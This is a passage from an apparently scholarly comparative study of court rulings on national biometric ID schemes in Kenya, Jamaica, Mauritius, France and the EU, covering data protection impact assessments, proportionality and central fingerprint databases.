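The Katiba Institute, which litigates to enforce Kenya's constitution, went to court within a week, as did Yash Pal Ghai, a constitutional scholar who had enrolled. They relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which the High Court of Kenya sets out in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021).

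Section 31 requires data controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purpose, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned, and list the safeguards. The controller must submit the report to the Data Commissioner sixty days before processing starts. For Huduma Namba, officials would have had to explain in writing why they needed a central database, how a leak would affect the people in it, and how they would prevent one.

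They had not done so. The government argued that it had finished the mass collection in 2019, months before the Act came into force, and that a new duty could not apply to work already done. This was a respectable argument, since courts generally presume that a statute does not apply retrospectively unless Parliament has indicated otherwise.

Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected it on 14 October 2021. He reasoned that Kenya's constitution had protected privacy since 2010 and the Act merely gave effect to that right, so section 31 placed no new burden on the state. The government had chosen "to put the cart before the horse" by collecting first and legislating afterwards. He added that the 2020 judgment had already applied the Act to the NIIMS data and that nobody had overturned it. The Data Commissioner, who sided with the government, had weakened her own position by arguing both that the applicants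 should have used the Act's complaints procedure and that section 31 of the same Act did not cover the data at issue.

Her objection did succeed against Ghai. The state held his data, so he could have complained to the Commissioner, and the judge ruled that he had to do that before suing. The Katiba Institute had no data in the register and so no right to complain, which left it free to sue in the public interest. This odd result helps organisations that plan such cases.

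Ngaah quashed the decision to roll out the card and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before it processed the data or issued any cards. He refused to also forbid the rollout because nobody had told him whether it was still going on. He did not order the state to delete any data, and the applicants' requests had concerned the rollout. The Court of Appeal refused the government's request to suspend the ruling.

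The scheme faced a second legal problem. Another High Court bench, with Ngaah presiding, had annulled the whole 2018 law because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate. That contradicted the January 2020 finding, and the government had appealed. Ngaah left the question open in the Huduma case but remarked that the entire enrolment might have no legal effect. The dispute resembles the one over the Aadhaar Act's passage as a money bill.

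### Why a duty of procedure gave judges a firmer hold

The courts used the right to privacy to remove two powers the government did not plan to use, and section 31 to stop the card. Both protect much the same interest, and the outcomes differed mostly because they require a judge to decide different questions.

A judge deciding whether a database violates privacy must weigh its benefits against its risks. Ministries with plenty of data forecast the benefits, but the harms have usually not happened yet. In 2020 the judges remarked that the petitioners had no evidence of actual violations, but the system was not yet operating. Under section 31 a judge needs only to establish that the processing is risky, that the law requires an assessment and that there isn't one. The government could not dispute that the assessment was missing. Ngaah could rule without saying that Kenya should not have a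 digital identity card, which made his ruling easier to defend against the charge that judges were making policy.

The same feature makes the protection weak, because an official can fix a missing document by writing it. The agency that wants the scheme assesses its necessity and proportionality, and the Commissioner reviews that assessment. A court that checks only whether the assessment exists will let a bad scheme through as long as the agency has described it properly. The duty is most useful if judges are willing to read the assessment, but Kenya's later cases give little sign that they have been.

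### Maisha Namba: two halts and two releases

William Ruto became president in September 2022, and his government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba ("maisha" is Swahili for "life"). The scheme consists of a personal number, a new identity card with a chip, a digital version of the card, and a central population register. On 1 November 2023 the government decided to launch it.

The Katiba Institute sued again over the same omission. On 5 December 2023 Justice John Chigiti gave it permission to bring the case and barred any rollout or pilot "before and without a data protection impact assessment", according to K24 TV. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* noted how closely this followed the Huduma ruling. It is unclear why officials risked losing on section 31 again, two years after their first loss, but they may have thought the new card was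 only an update of the old one.

Chigiti lifted his order on 23 February 2024 after learning of a similar case in the High Court's constitutional division, wrote Kagonye (2024), in *Bitok welcomes order allowing Maisha Namba rollout*. The interior ministry had argued that the two divisions might reach conflicting judgments and that the Katiba Institute had not disclosed the second petition, according to Olage (2024), in *Court Clears Way for Maisha Namba Implementation*. Chigiti sent the Institute's case to the constitutional division. The reasons for the transfer were procedural and had no bearing on whether the assessment was still missing. Printing resumed, with some 600,000 applications for new or replacement cards waiting by then, as Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction* reported.

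Haki na Sheria, a group based in the north-east that works for people denied citizenship papers, had filed the other petition in December 2023. According to Privacy International's *Haki na Sheria v Maisha Namba*, the group asked the court to prohibit the rollout until the scheme complied with the constitution. Its main concern was the exclusion of marginalised communities. Privacy International, a British campaign group, gave expert evidence in June 2024.

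That July the government issued a press statement on the progress of the cards. Haki na Sheria read it as announcing mass enrolment and asked the court for an urgent order. According to Muthoni (2024), in *High Court slams brakes on Maisha Namba rollout*, its lawyers objected that private firms would have access to the system. They also objected that the card would expire after ten years, so someone who could not pay for a new one might come to count as a foreigner. They complained about the fees of 300 shillings for a first card, which had previously been free, and 1,000 for a renewal. They doubted that the state could refund millions of small fees if the court later found the scheme unconstitutional.

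Justice Lawrence Mugambi granted the order on 25 July 2024, halting all four parts of the scheme. He reasoned that the damage would be hard to undo if the scheme proved unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*.

Eighteen days later he reversed himself, for reasons reported in Eastleigh Voice's *Court lifts order barring issuance of Maisha cards*. He now accepted that the press statement had only reported on a rollout already under way, and that Haki na Sheria had misinformed him by describing a new one. The department had also carried out an impact assessment, which the Data Commissioner had accepted. If the court eventually found a breach, the people affected could still seek a remedy under the Data Protection Act. Finally, keeping the order was not in the public interest, because suspending registration had an immediate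 effect on "very large populations of people" (ruling quoted in Walter, 2024, *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*).

Mugambi's weakest reason was that the court had already dealt with the rollout in the Katiba Institute's case and could not do so again. allAfrica quotes him as saying that this case had been "determined on merits", but Eastleigh Voice reported that it was still active. Chigiti had sent it to another division for a hearing less than six months earlier. Unless a judge decided it in between, Mugambi treated an open question as settled. When the government made the same kind of argument against the Nubian Rights Forum in 2020, the three judges replied that courts should use the rule against rehearing decided matters sparingly in constitutional cases.

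His first reason also favors a government that moves quickly. He stopped the scheme in July because it would be hard to reverse, but in August he treated the fact that it was already running as a reason not to stop it.

### What the halts cost people waiting for cards

When Ngaah stopped the Huduma card in 2021, an 18-year-old could still apply for the ordinary identity card. Under Maisha Namba, the new card was the ordinary card, and the state issued no other. Julius Bitok, the senior official in charge, told the court that the July 2024 order had stopped registration for everyone who had turned 18 and replacements for everyone who had lost a card. Kenyans need the card to get a driving licence, register a business or take up many jobs. Eastleigh Voice reported that thousands of students risked missing government loans after a halt to printing.

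Bitok told the court that the backlog stood at 1,215,095 on 31 July 2024 and was growing by 10,000 a day. At that rate, the July order explains only a small part of the backlog. It had been in force for six days, enough to delay about 60,000 applications, and could have delayed roughly 180,000 by the time Mugambi lifted it on 12 August. The first halt was far more harmful. It lasted eighty days, and 600,000 applications were waiting at the end of it, an average of 7,500 a day. Much of the July backlog therefore dated from before the second order, and some of it presumably came from slow printing.

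Even 180,000 delayed applications is a serious harm, and it fell on people who had no part in the lawsuit. The petitioners asked the judge to protect Kenyans from a risk to their data, but many of those Kenyans would probably have preferred to get the card. The judge could have reduced the harm with a narrower order that let the state print cards but kept private firms out of the register and suspended the digital version. The July order made no such distinctions. The judge could also have asked the department whether it was technically possible to print a card without assigning a Maisha number.

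The government had made the new scheme the only way to get an identity card, a long-established document that people need. An interim order halting the scheme would therefore do much more harm, because it would also stop people from getting cards. The government may not have intended this, since a state that modernises its identity card will naturally stop printing the old one.

### The rollout in 2026

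Mugambi's August 2024 ruling lifted the interim order but left Haki na Sheria's petition pending. The judge expressly allowed for a later finding of breach, and the court went on to hear the petition. Agathis therefore overstates the ruling's legal effect in writing that it effectively dismissed the constitutional claims. In practice, though, that description is nearly right, because no final judgment appears to have followed and nothing has interrupted the rollout since.

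Belio Kipsang, who now runs the department, said it had produced more than 1.5 million cards between January and May 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). The department aims for three million by the end of the year (Kihaki, *PS Kipsang*). The 1.5 million figure is hard to reconcile with *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026), because its July total would mean that almost no cards were produced in the two years before 2026. The two counts may cover different things. On either count, a court that now ruled against the scheme would have to decide what to do about well over a million cards in use.

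In June 2026 more than half a million of the new cards lay uncollected in government offices, according to The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026). Thiong'o, in *Why 600,000 Kenyans risk being locked out of 2027 elections*, warns that their owners may be unable to vote next year. The backlog is about as large as the one when Chigiti lifted the first halt, but no court order caused it.

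### Nubian and Somali Kenyans

The first petitioners worried at least as much about people being excluded from the register as about people being included. Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to East Africa, and the state has long questioned their citizenship. Registration officers may demand extra evidence from applicants in certain areas, a process known as vetting. Two African human rights bodies, one in 2011 and the other in 2015, had found that Kenya violated Nubians' rights.

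Huduma Namba threatened to make this worse. People had to show identity papers to enrol, and the government planned to tie the number to health care, school, farm subsidies and cash transfers. Anyone whom officials had wrongly refused an identity card would then lose those too. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* estimates that millions of residents were at risk of exclusion, though this is a campaign group's projection of what might have happened.

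The High Court of Kenya rejected the discrimination claim in 2020. The judges said that the amendment treated Nubians like everyone else, and that if the problem lay in older laws on identity cards, the petitioners should challenge those. They accepted that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might be excluded, but thought that regulations could address this. Their reasoning misses how the amendment and the older laws work together, because a rule that everyone must show a card is neutral only if everyone can get one.

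For some Somali Kenyans, the database itself caused the exclusion. During droughts, families in the north-east had registered at refugee camps to get food. When their children later applied for identity cards, a fingerprint search found them in the refugee records, and officials turned them away as foreigners. The software had matched the right people but officials drew the wrong conclusion, so a more accurate system would only have led to more wrongful refusals.

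Haki na Sheria took this problem to the High Court in Garissa, which held that refusing the documents was unconstitutional. The judge ordered the state to remove wrongly registered citizens from the refugee databases within sixty days and to set up committees to clear the remaining cases, according to JURIST's *Kenya high court affirms citizenship rights of Somali Kenyan nationals*. This probably did more for those affected than any order against the national scheme, because it gave officials specific records to correct and a deadline.

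Ruto has promised to end the vetting, and Eastleigh Voice has reported Nubians' demands that he keep his promise. The government says its reforms are removing obstacles (Gwengi, *PS Omollo defends ID reforms, says drive is restoring inclusion*). A citizenship bill before Parliament would create a procedure for recognising stateless people and remove the time limits on registering them. Namati Kenya, a legal aid group, welcomed the bill in March 2026 but asked for amendments (Wambui, *Kenya*, 2026). If the bill passes, it will address the cause of the exclusion, which the lawsuits over data protection could not address.

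### The case against IDEMIA in France

The Nubian Rights Forum had also complained about the supplier, IDEMIA, a French company that provided the equipment for collecting Huduma Namba data. The Forum argued that there was no public record of how IDEMIA had won the contract. The state might have awarded it before Parliament passed the law. The Kenyan judges' orders did not apply to the company.

Data Rights, a French organisation, and its two Kenyan partners also brought a case against IDEMIA in France. A French law of March 2017 requires large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that identifies serious human rights risks in their operations, including those abroad, and sets out how they will prevent them. The groups claimed that IDEMIA had neglected this duty in Kenya. The case ended in mediation and a revised plan, so no French court ruled on whether the company had broken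 the law.

Agathis regards this as a success and considers such claims particularly useful where people suspect corruption, because a foreign court can examine the supplier when the government is unwilling to examine itself. Agathis also concedes that the new plan helps IDEMIA protect itself against the next lawsuit. It is also awkward that a French statute sets the terms on which an African state may buy equipment, when that state had no say in the statute.

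The practical effect in Kenya was small because Huduma Namba had already ended, and IDEMIA's promise does not bind the Kenyan state or any other supplier the state chooses. The plan could matter more in the next country that buys from IDEMIA, if someone there checks whether the company follows it.

### Worldcoin: an order to delete

In May 2025 the High Court issued a stronger order against a private company than it ever had against the state. Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, had scanned the irises of several hundred thousand Kenyans and given them cryptocurrency in return. The Katiba Institute and others sued. Justice Roselyne Aburili held that the operators had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency was not valid. She prohibited further processing and ordered the operators to delete the biometric data within seven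 days, under the Data Commissioner's supervision.

The 2021 Huduma ruling was also based on the lack of a data protection impact assessment. The judge ordered the government to complete one before continuing with the scheme, and the state kept the fingerprints it had already collected.

Part of the difference is legal. Worldcoin relied on people's consent and had no grounds to keep their data once that consent failed, while the government could cite a statute. The applicants had also asked for different things. But the consequences must have mattered too. Nobody in Kenya needed Worldcoin to vote or find a job, so deletion harmed only the company, and the government itself had suspended the project in August 2023. An order to erase a national register would have put the court in conflict with the government and undone the enrolment of millions of people, many of whom had queued for hours in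 2019 for a number they can't use today.

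## Jamaica: a court strikes down the whole Act

Three judges of Jamaica's Supreme Court declared the whole National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 void on 12 April 2019. The Act had not yet come into force, so nobody had enrolled under it, whereas the judges in India and Kenya were dealing with databases that already held millions of people's fingerprints.

### What the 2017 Act required

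The Act was to set up the National Identification System (NIDS). Parliament passed it on 21 November 2017 with the opposition People's National Party (PNP) absent, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019). The Gleaner reports 268 amendments to the bill, while Biometric Update's *Jamaica's Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system* reports 168 and mentions complaints that the government was rushing the bill through. *Risking identity* (2020), an academic case study, faults the government for paying too little attention to public consultation and citizens' rights. The scheme was to start in September 2019, according to Jamaica Global Online.

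The Supreme Court of Jamaica's judgment reproduces the Act's main clauses. Section 20 required every citizen, and every foreigner who had lived legally in Jamaica for at least six months of the previous year, to apply for enrolment. Parents had to apply for their children, and the children could not opt out later. Refusing without a reasonable excuse was an offence. A conviction would not go on the person's criminal record, and a court could not jail someone merely for failing to pay the fine. But the duty to enrol continued after a conviction, so the state could prosecute the same person again.

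The database had to include a photograph, fingerprints, eye colour and, for adults, a signature. The authority running it could add iris or retina scans, vein patterns and blood type. If it could not get an iris or vein scan, it could take two out of footprints, toe prints and palm prints. The Act excluded DNA. It required a person's height, addresses, parents' names and marital history, and existing reference numbers such as those for tax, passport, driving licence, voting, welfare and the national health fund. People could volunteer their race and religion.

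Section 41 required every public body to ask an enrolled person for the new number or card before providing goods or services, except in emergencies. Private companies could also ask for either one. Jamaicans living abroad would have had to enrol to buy or sell land in Jamaica, according to Jamaica Global Online.

Police access needed a judge's approval. An officer ranked senior superintendent or higher could apply to the Supreme Court for someone's fingerprints or other core biometrics, without that person being told or heard. The authority could also ask a judge to release other identity information to detect crime or protect national security, again without a hearing for the person. India's Aadhaar Act allows no such disclosure of fingerprints.

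### A claimant who wanted an identity system

Julian Robinson, a member of parliament and the PNP's general secretary, challenged about a dozen sections of the Act. He did not oppose national identification, and told the court that the idea had begun under an earlier PNP government. The Attorney General, Marlene Malahoo Forte, asked the judges to dismiss parts of his claim as "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". Chief Justice Bryan Sykes replied that judges have no legal test for "naked politics".

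She also argued that the claim was premature, because the government was still preparing a data protection law and regulations. Sykes rejected this argument. Jamaica's Charter of rights lets people sue over a likely breach before it happens, and he held that a court must judge the existing law, not what a government intends to add. Kenya's judges instead let Huduma Namba go ahead in 2020 on condition that regulations came first.

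### The test from Canada

Jamaica adopted its present Charter in 2011. It forbids Parliament to infringe the listed rights unless doing so is "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", a phrase that closely follows the Canadian constitution. Sykes concluded that Jamaica's Parliament had also wanted the Canadian test.

That test is the version of the proportionality test that Canada's Supreme Court set out in *R v Oakes* in 1986. The defendant was charged with possessing drugs in order to sell them, and a statute presumed that he meant to sell them unless he could show otherwise.

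The Canadian steps resemble the ones the Indian majority used. The main difference was the burden of proof. Under Sykes's version, the claimant need only show that a breach is likely, and can do so from the wording of the Act. The state must then justify the breach with strong evidence, and the claimant wins if the judges are undecided. Sykes reasoned that ministers have the Cabinet papers and research behind a law, while a citizen usually does not. In India, the majority upheld Aadhaar for welfare partly because the petitioners could not suggest a milder measure.

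Sykes rejected the practice, followed by many Canadian judges, of deferring to legislatures on social and economic policy, as well as the similar latitude that the European Court of Human Rights gives governments. Jamaica's Court of Appeal had not yet ruled on the burden of proof under the new Charter, so his strict approach was open to challenge in a higher court.

### Why compulsion failed

The government's evidence came from one witness, Jacqueline Lynch Stewart, a senior official in the Prime Minister's office. She said many people aged 15 to 18 had left school unable to prove their identity, which kept them from finding work. She also cited fraud, money laundering and Jamaica's international obligations to combat them, and said these problems would get worse unless the Act took effect in its existing form.

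She gave no figures for any of this. Sykes wondered how schools had identified these teenagers for ten years or more, and how banks had complied with two decades of rules requiring them to know their customers. The government's policy paper did cite a survey of 1,050 people in Jamaica and abroad, from which it concluded that people viewed the system favourably and would enrol. But that conclusion undermined the case for prosecuting people who didn't enrol. The paper also did not explain how the researchers had chosen the respondents.

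Above all, the government offered no evidence that it had considered anything milder than a criminal penalty. The first card was to be free, so ministers could at least have tried publicizing it and making enrolment convenient before threatening fines. The Attorney General said only that a compulsory system needs some means of enforcement, which doesn't explain why the system had to be compulsory.

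Jamaica's government might have done better on this point if it had submitted more evidence. Sykes acknowledged that India's government had submitted extensive evidence of welfare money failing to reach the poor, while Jamaica's had submitted almost none. His judgment leaves open whether compulsory enrolment could ever be lawful, but makes it hard to justify, because he held that forcing someone to give biometrics infringes privacy and liberty and amounts to a search. He added that the state cannot escape the right to privacy by using unobtrusive methods such as face recognition. The case did not concern street cameras, but a claimant in a future case about them could quote that remark.

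Sykes also found that sections 20 and 41 breached the right to equality. A public body could accept a tourist's passport as identification, but had to demand the new number from a Jamaican, even one with an equally good passport. The Attorney General replied that the Act treated all Jamaicans alike, but Sykes thought the proper comparison was between Jamaicans and foreigners seeking the same service. Parliament could have removed this objection fairly easily by letting Jamaicans use other reliable documents.

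### When the state already has the data

The government also argued that people already gave much of this information to public offices. Sykes answered that no single number had previously linked the records. The tax office, the passport office and the health fund each identify a person by a different number. The Act would have stored all those numbers in one database with a new, permanent number, which every public body would have had to request. Over time, an official could have used that number to connect the separate records.

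Sykes took much of this reasoning from D.Y. Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case. Sykes thought Chandrachud had "destroyed the notion" that the state may freely take information again because it already has something similar. Combining records and analysing them automatically can reveal facts that the person never disclosed. Sykes quoted an article by the legal scholar Christina Moniodis, who calls information "recombinant" because the results of one analysis can feed another. He also mentioned "self-learning" machines and said that the majority judges in the Indian case did not seem to fully understand what such machines made possible.

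One clause of the Jamaican Act supports his concern particularly well. It required the database to record each disclosure of a person's information to an outside organisation and the purpose of the request. People could ask to see this record, which would have helped them discover misuse, but it could also have shown officials which banks and offices a person dealt with, and why.

Critics can fairly object that Sykes demanded figures from the government but accepted predictions of profiling based on the Act's wording. The Charter largely explains the difference, because it protects people against likely breaches and puts the burden of justification on the state. Sykes found only that the Act made profiling possible and that governments tend to use the powers they have, not that the government intended to profile anyone.

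### Why a losing opinion could persuade

Neither the Indian majority's opinion nor Chandrachud's dissent was binding in Jamaica, so Sykes and his colleague David Batts could use whichever they found more convincing. The Jamaican hearing began less than four weeks after the Indian ruling.

Chandrachud's dissent suited Jamaican law better. It put the burden of proof on the state, as *Oakes* does. According to Biometric Update, Batts also quoted Chandrachud at length and pointed out that Jamaica's constitution expressly guarantees privacy, while India's does not.

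Sykes adopted the Indian majority's principles for collecting data, such as consent and limits on purpose and storage, but preferred the way Chandrachud applied them in dissent. Such borrowing can become a search for quotations, because a judge who looks abroad will usually find someone who agrees. The dissent probably did not decide the case, since the government had failed to justify compulsion under *Oakes* and would have failed without any Indian authority. Chandrachud's contribution was to explain how a register of ordinary facts could become dangerous, which is difficult to show before a system exists.

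Sykes also described Aadhaar too favourably. He called it voluntary, although people needed it for subsidies, and wrote that India's court had struck down the provisions that in effect made it mandatory. But the majority had upheld the most important of them, section 7. The two schemes therefore differed less than he suggested, although India, unlike Jamaica, never threatened to prosecute people for not enrolling.

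### Why the judges did not trim the Act

Robinson had asked the court to strike out particular sections, and his lawyers said that he was not challenging the Act as such, but the judges struck down the whole Act. Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) records Sykes's announcement that, once the judges had declared some provisions unconstitutional, "what was left in the NIDS Act could not stand".

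The court's decision to strike down the whole Act is understandable because the sections under challenge included those that created the database, required enrolment and assigned the number. Without them, the authority would have had no records to check and nobody to issue a card to. By contrast, India's court could remove private companies' access under section 57 and leave a working welfare system.

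The judges could also strike down the Act with little disruption to the public. Nobody depended on the new card for food or was waiting for one to get a job. Sykes observed that Jamaican society was still functioning more than a year after the Act had passed, although the government called the Act urgent. If Indian judges had voided Aadhaar in 2018, they would have had to work out how hundreds of millions of people would collect their rations.

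### The voluntary Act of 2021

Greaves reports in *Jamaican government to review Supreme Court ruling on NIDS* that the government said it respected the ruling and would study it. Three business associations supported the decision but urged both parties to agree on a new bill quickly. The government revised its policy, and in December 2020 Prime Minister Andrew Holness presented a bill for a voluntary system, according to the Jamaica Observer (2021). Officials explained the bill at online town hall meetings, and Parliament passed it in 2021.

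The new Act dropped compulsory enrolment, the main reason the old one was struck down. The government also promised to use less biometric data. The programme's manager told one of the meetings that it would use only the face and fingerprints, to make sure that each identity was unique, Our Today reported. The old Act's much longer list included irises, veins and toe prints. But checking that nobody has enrolled twice requires a one-to-many search of a central database, so the state would still hold searchable faces and fingerprints of everyone who joined.

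The replacement bill, which NIDS Focus reproduces, kept much of the institutional design. It again put one authority in charge of both civil registration and the identification system, and again covered citizens and ordinary residents. The manager stressed that no single employee could produce a card and that enrolment officers could not type in basic identity details themselves. These rules protect people against a corrupt clerk, but not against a government that wants to use the database for other purposes. On that risk, the August 2021 text of the Parliament of Jamaica's *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (2021) includes a duty of secrecy and a clause providing for review of the Act.

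The same text includes powers of search and seizure in its part on offences and enforcement. Making enrolment voluntary does not by itself limit what the police may see. Someone who enrols to open a bank account has not agreed to let detectives compare her fingerprints with those from a crime scene. The old requirement to go before a Supreme Court judge was a safeguard, but it would have been stronger if the person affected, or an independent lawyer, could argue against the request.

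A voluntary card can also become necessary if banks and public offices stop accepting anything else, much as Aadhaar has for Indians who want subsidised cooking gas. The 2019 judgment would then give Jamaicans a good argument. Sykes found no rational reason for a public body to refuse other reliable identification, and he noted that the Charter binds private parties as well as the state. A customer whose bank insisted on the new card could therefore try to sue the bank.

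## Mauritius, France and the European Union: whether fingerprints may be kept in a central database

Jamaica's Supreme Court objected to forcing people to enrol, but courts in Mauritius, France and the European Union largely accepted that a state may take its citizens' fingerprints. The dispute there was about where the state may keep them. Officials can store the prints on a chip in the holder's card and erase their own copy, or keep a copy in a central database. The chip is enough to check that a card belongs to the person presenting it, but officials need a database to search for duplicate enrolments or identify a fingerprint from a crime scene.

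### Mauritius deletes the fingerprints and keeps the photographs

The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (2016) recounts that a Mauritian law of 1985 provided for identity cards with the holder's name and signature. In 2013 the government introduced a smart card that held fingerprints on a chip, and also stored them in a central database. L'Express reported that the project cost 1.1 billion rupees. Maharajah Madhewoo refused to apply for a card and went to court. So did Pravind Jugnauth, who then led an opposition party.

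On 29 May 2015, the Supreme Court of Mauritius ruled that the state could take fingerprints because it accepted evidence that this stops people from applying for several cards, according to Biometric Update's *UN finds storing biometric data on Mauritius ID cards violates privacy*. An article on the legal site Mondaq explains that the judges held that a law on storing the prints could be justified in the interests of public order, but that the existing provisions were unconstitutional. Parliament was therefore free to pass a better law.

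By then Jugnauth's party was in government, so the state had less reason to resist than most governments would. LALIT, a small left-wing party, complained that the ruling alliance had promised to destroy the centrally stored data on taking office but had instead waited for the judges to rule.

The state then gave up the fingerprint database but kept the prints on the cards, according to GCN Chambers' *UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Mauritius ID card scheme*. The government assured the public that it had deleted the central copies. Le Mauricien's *The Slippery National Identity Card*, a critical commentary, reports that the photographs stayed in the database. The minister, Roshi Bhadain, called the fingerprints "one-to-one" and the photographs "one-to-many". The commentary argued that keeping the photographs broke the ruling. The ruling's wording supports that argument, because the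 judges had condemned the storage of fingerprints "and other personal biometric data".

The outcome is also odd because the court had allowed fingerprinting to expose duplicate applications, but once the state has deleted the old prints, it has nothing to compare a new applicant's prints with. If it still looks for duplicates, it has to search the photographs. Deleting the prints protected people from having them searched for a match to a crime-scene fingerprint, but the state kept their photographs, and street cameras can capture faces.

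### The complaint to the United Nations

Madhewoo appealed on the points he had lost, including the duty to give fingerprints at all. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council called the Supreme Court's judgment "impressive" and dismissed his appeal on 31 October 2016. He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, an expert body that monitors whether states comply with a treaty on civil and political rights. It can find that a state has broken the treaty, but it cannot enforce its findings.

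The UN Human Rights Committee found for Madhewoo in March 2021, with two members dissenting (*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)*, 2021). Mauritius had not supplied the information the Committee wanted about how it protected the fingerprints on the cards, such as who could read them and how the state prevented copying. The Committee therefore could not conclude that there were sufficient guarantees against abuse, and it held that keeping Madhewoo's prints on a card would be an arbitrary interference with his privacy (Power Law Africa, *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy*, 2021). It asked Mauritius to review the practice.

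This finding is narrow. It rests on the state's failure to answer, and a government that published proper rules on encryption and access might well satisfy the Committee. Even LALIT, which opposed the card, called the findings "threadbare" and cited one of the dissenters, who thought the Committee should have invited outside submissions on such a complex matter. The finding also concerned data on the card, so it did not cover the photographs in the database.

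A thief may get one person's fingerprints by stealing a card, but everyone's by breaking into a national database. This makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, GCN Chambers's view that storage on the card is "manifestly worse" than storage in the database. But the smaller scale of the theft doesn't help the person whose card is stolen, and the Committee was right to ask what protects her.

### The French "file of honest people"

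French legislators debated the same choice in 2011 and 2012, when they considered a bill against identity fraud that would have put the data of everyone with a passport or identity card in a single file. Pillet (2011), who reported on the bill for the Senate's law committee, warned that the file would be larger than any before it and would eventually cover the whole population.

The two chambers disagreed mainly about how to connect fingerprints with names. The lower house wanted a "strong link", which files each person's prints with their identity, while the senators wanted a "weak link", which connects each identity only to a large group of prints. For example, a file could sort the fingerprints of 60 million people into 100,000 drawers and record only a drawer number for each person. An impostor who claims to be Marie Dupont will almost certainly be caught, because his fingerprints are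 unlikely to be in her drawer. But a detective with a print from a burglary can only narrow the search to about 600 people, which is of little use.

An amendment in the Assemblée nationale tried to write the weak link into the bill and to rule out face recognition. It noted that senators had voted 340 to 4 against the lower house's file. The drawback of the weak link is that it shows an applicant is lying about his identity without showing who he is. After the strong link had failed, Le Fur argued to the interior minister in *Question écrite n° 11499* that only a file that ties prints to identities can unmask impostors.

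The lower house had the final vote and kept the strong link but restricted the file's uses. Pillet (2012) welcomed the restrictions as a sign that deputies had recognised the danger. Senators including François Rebsamen then referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes.

On 22 March 2012 the Council struck down the article that created the file, along with nearly half the law, according to the law journal note *Le Conseil constitutionnel censure le « fichier des gens honnêtes »* (2012). The nickname in the title, "file of honest people", came from the bill's critics. In *Décision n° 2012-652 DC du 22 mars 2012* (2012), the Council relied on a combination of features: the file would have held almost everyone's fingerprints, officials could have identified a person from a print alone, and the police could have consulted it for purposes other than identity fraud.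 The law published in the Journal officiel, *Loi n° 2012-410 du 27 mars 2012* (2012), kept the provision for an electronic chip in identity cards and passports.

### The TES file of 2016

On 28 October 2016 the French government created a central file after all. The file, known as TES (for "secure electronic documents"), covers both passports and identity cards. Gaspard Koenig and his think tank GenerationLibre challenged it before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court (GenerationLibre, *Mémoire en réplique*, 2018). The court upheld the file in 2018.

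TES differs from the 2012 file mainly in how it can be searched. An official who has a name can call up that person's fingerprints and compare them with those of the applicant at the counter, but the decree provides no way to search from a fingerprint or a face to a name. The decree also withholds the fingerprints from the counter-terrorism officers who may consult the rest of the record. The government had evidently read the 2012 decision closely, and these limits can fairly be called compliance with it.

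Like the rejected file, TES ties fingerprints to named people, and it is about as large as that file would have been. A weak link between prints and names would have made searching from a print useless, whoever ran the database. TES has no such search because the decree forbids it and nobody has built the tool, but an administrator with a full copy of the data could use ordinary matching software to identify people from their prints.

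Parliament had authorised the first file by statute, while the government created the second by decree, without a parliamentary vote. Challenges to the decree therefore went to the Council of State, not the Constitutional Council. A later government could widen the file's uses by amending the decree, also without a vote. Opponents could challenge the amendment and cite the 2012 decision, but the file would already contain the fingerprints.

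### The European Union's fingerprint rule

A 2019 regulation required EU countries that issue identity cards to put a photograph and two fingerprints on the chip. In November 2021, a man in Wiesbaden, Germany, whose old card had a defective chip, applied for a new card without fingerprints, according to SCC Online's *Obligation to insert fingerprints into the storage medium of ID cards*. The city refused and he sued. The local court doubted that the regulation was valid and referred the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

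The German judges had reason to doubt the rule, which could reach 370 million of the Union's 440 million citizens. Authorities had detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and the number was falling, according to the extracts in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024). The judges also asked whether the legislature should have carried out a data protection impact assessment. That argument had stopped Kenya's Huduma card in 2021, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected it because the duty falls on whoever processes personal data, and legislators do not process any when they pass a regulation.

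On 21 March 2024 the Court of Justice accepted the storage of fingerprints on identity cards. It recognised two aims: to combat forgery and identity theft, and to let each country's equipment check cards issued by the others. Fingerprints make a card harder to forge, and storing complete prints rather than selected features makes it easier to use cards with the different matching systems in member states.

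The Court then asked whether fingerprints were strictly necessary. The rule would fail this test if a less intrusive measure could achieve its aims equally well. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints* (2024) explains that the judges rejected using a photograph alone because age, illness or surgery can change a face.

That test is generous to governments, because two biometrics will nearly always identify people a little better than one, and by the same logic three would be better than two. Under the EU's own instructions, officials compare the face first and check the fingerprints when they need to remove doubt, which suggests that fingerprints matter in only a minority of checks. A defender of the rule could reply that forgers are most likely to be among the doubtful cases.

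### Why the limits on storage mattered

If almost any useful biometric can pass the necessity test, the outcome must depend mostly on the last step, in which the Court weighed how serious the intrusion was. Its answer depended on what happens to the fingerprints after the scan. Authorised staff may collect them only to put them on the card, and the office that makes the card must normally erase its copy within 90 days. After that, the prints exist only on a chip that the holder keeps. The judges added that fingerprints by themselves do not give an overview of anyone's private life. That point is easier to accept when officials have no central set of prints to connect with other records.

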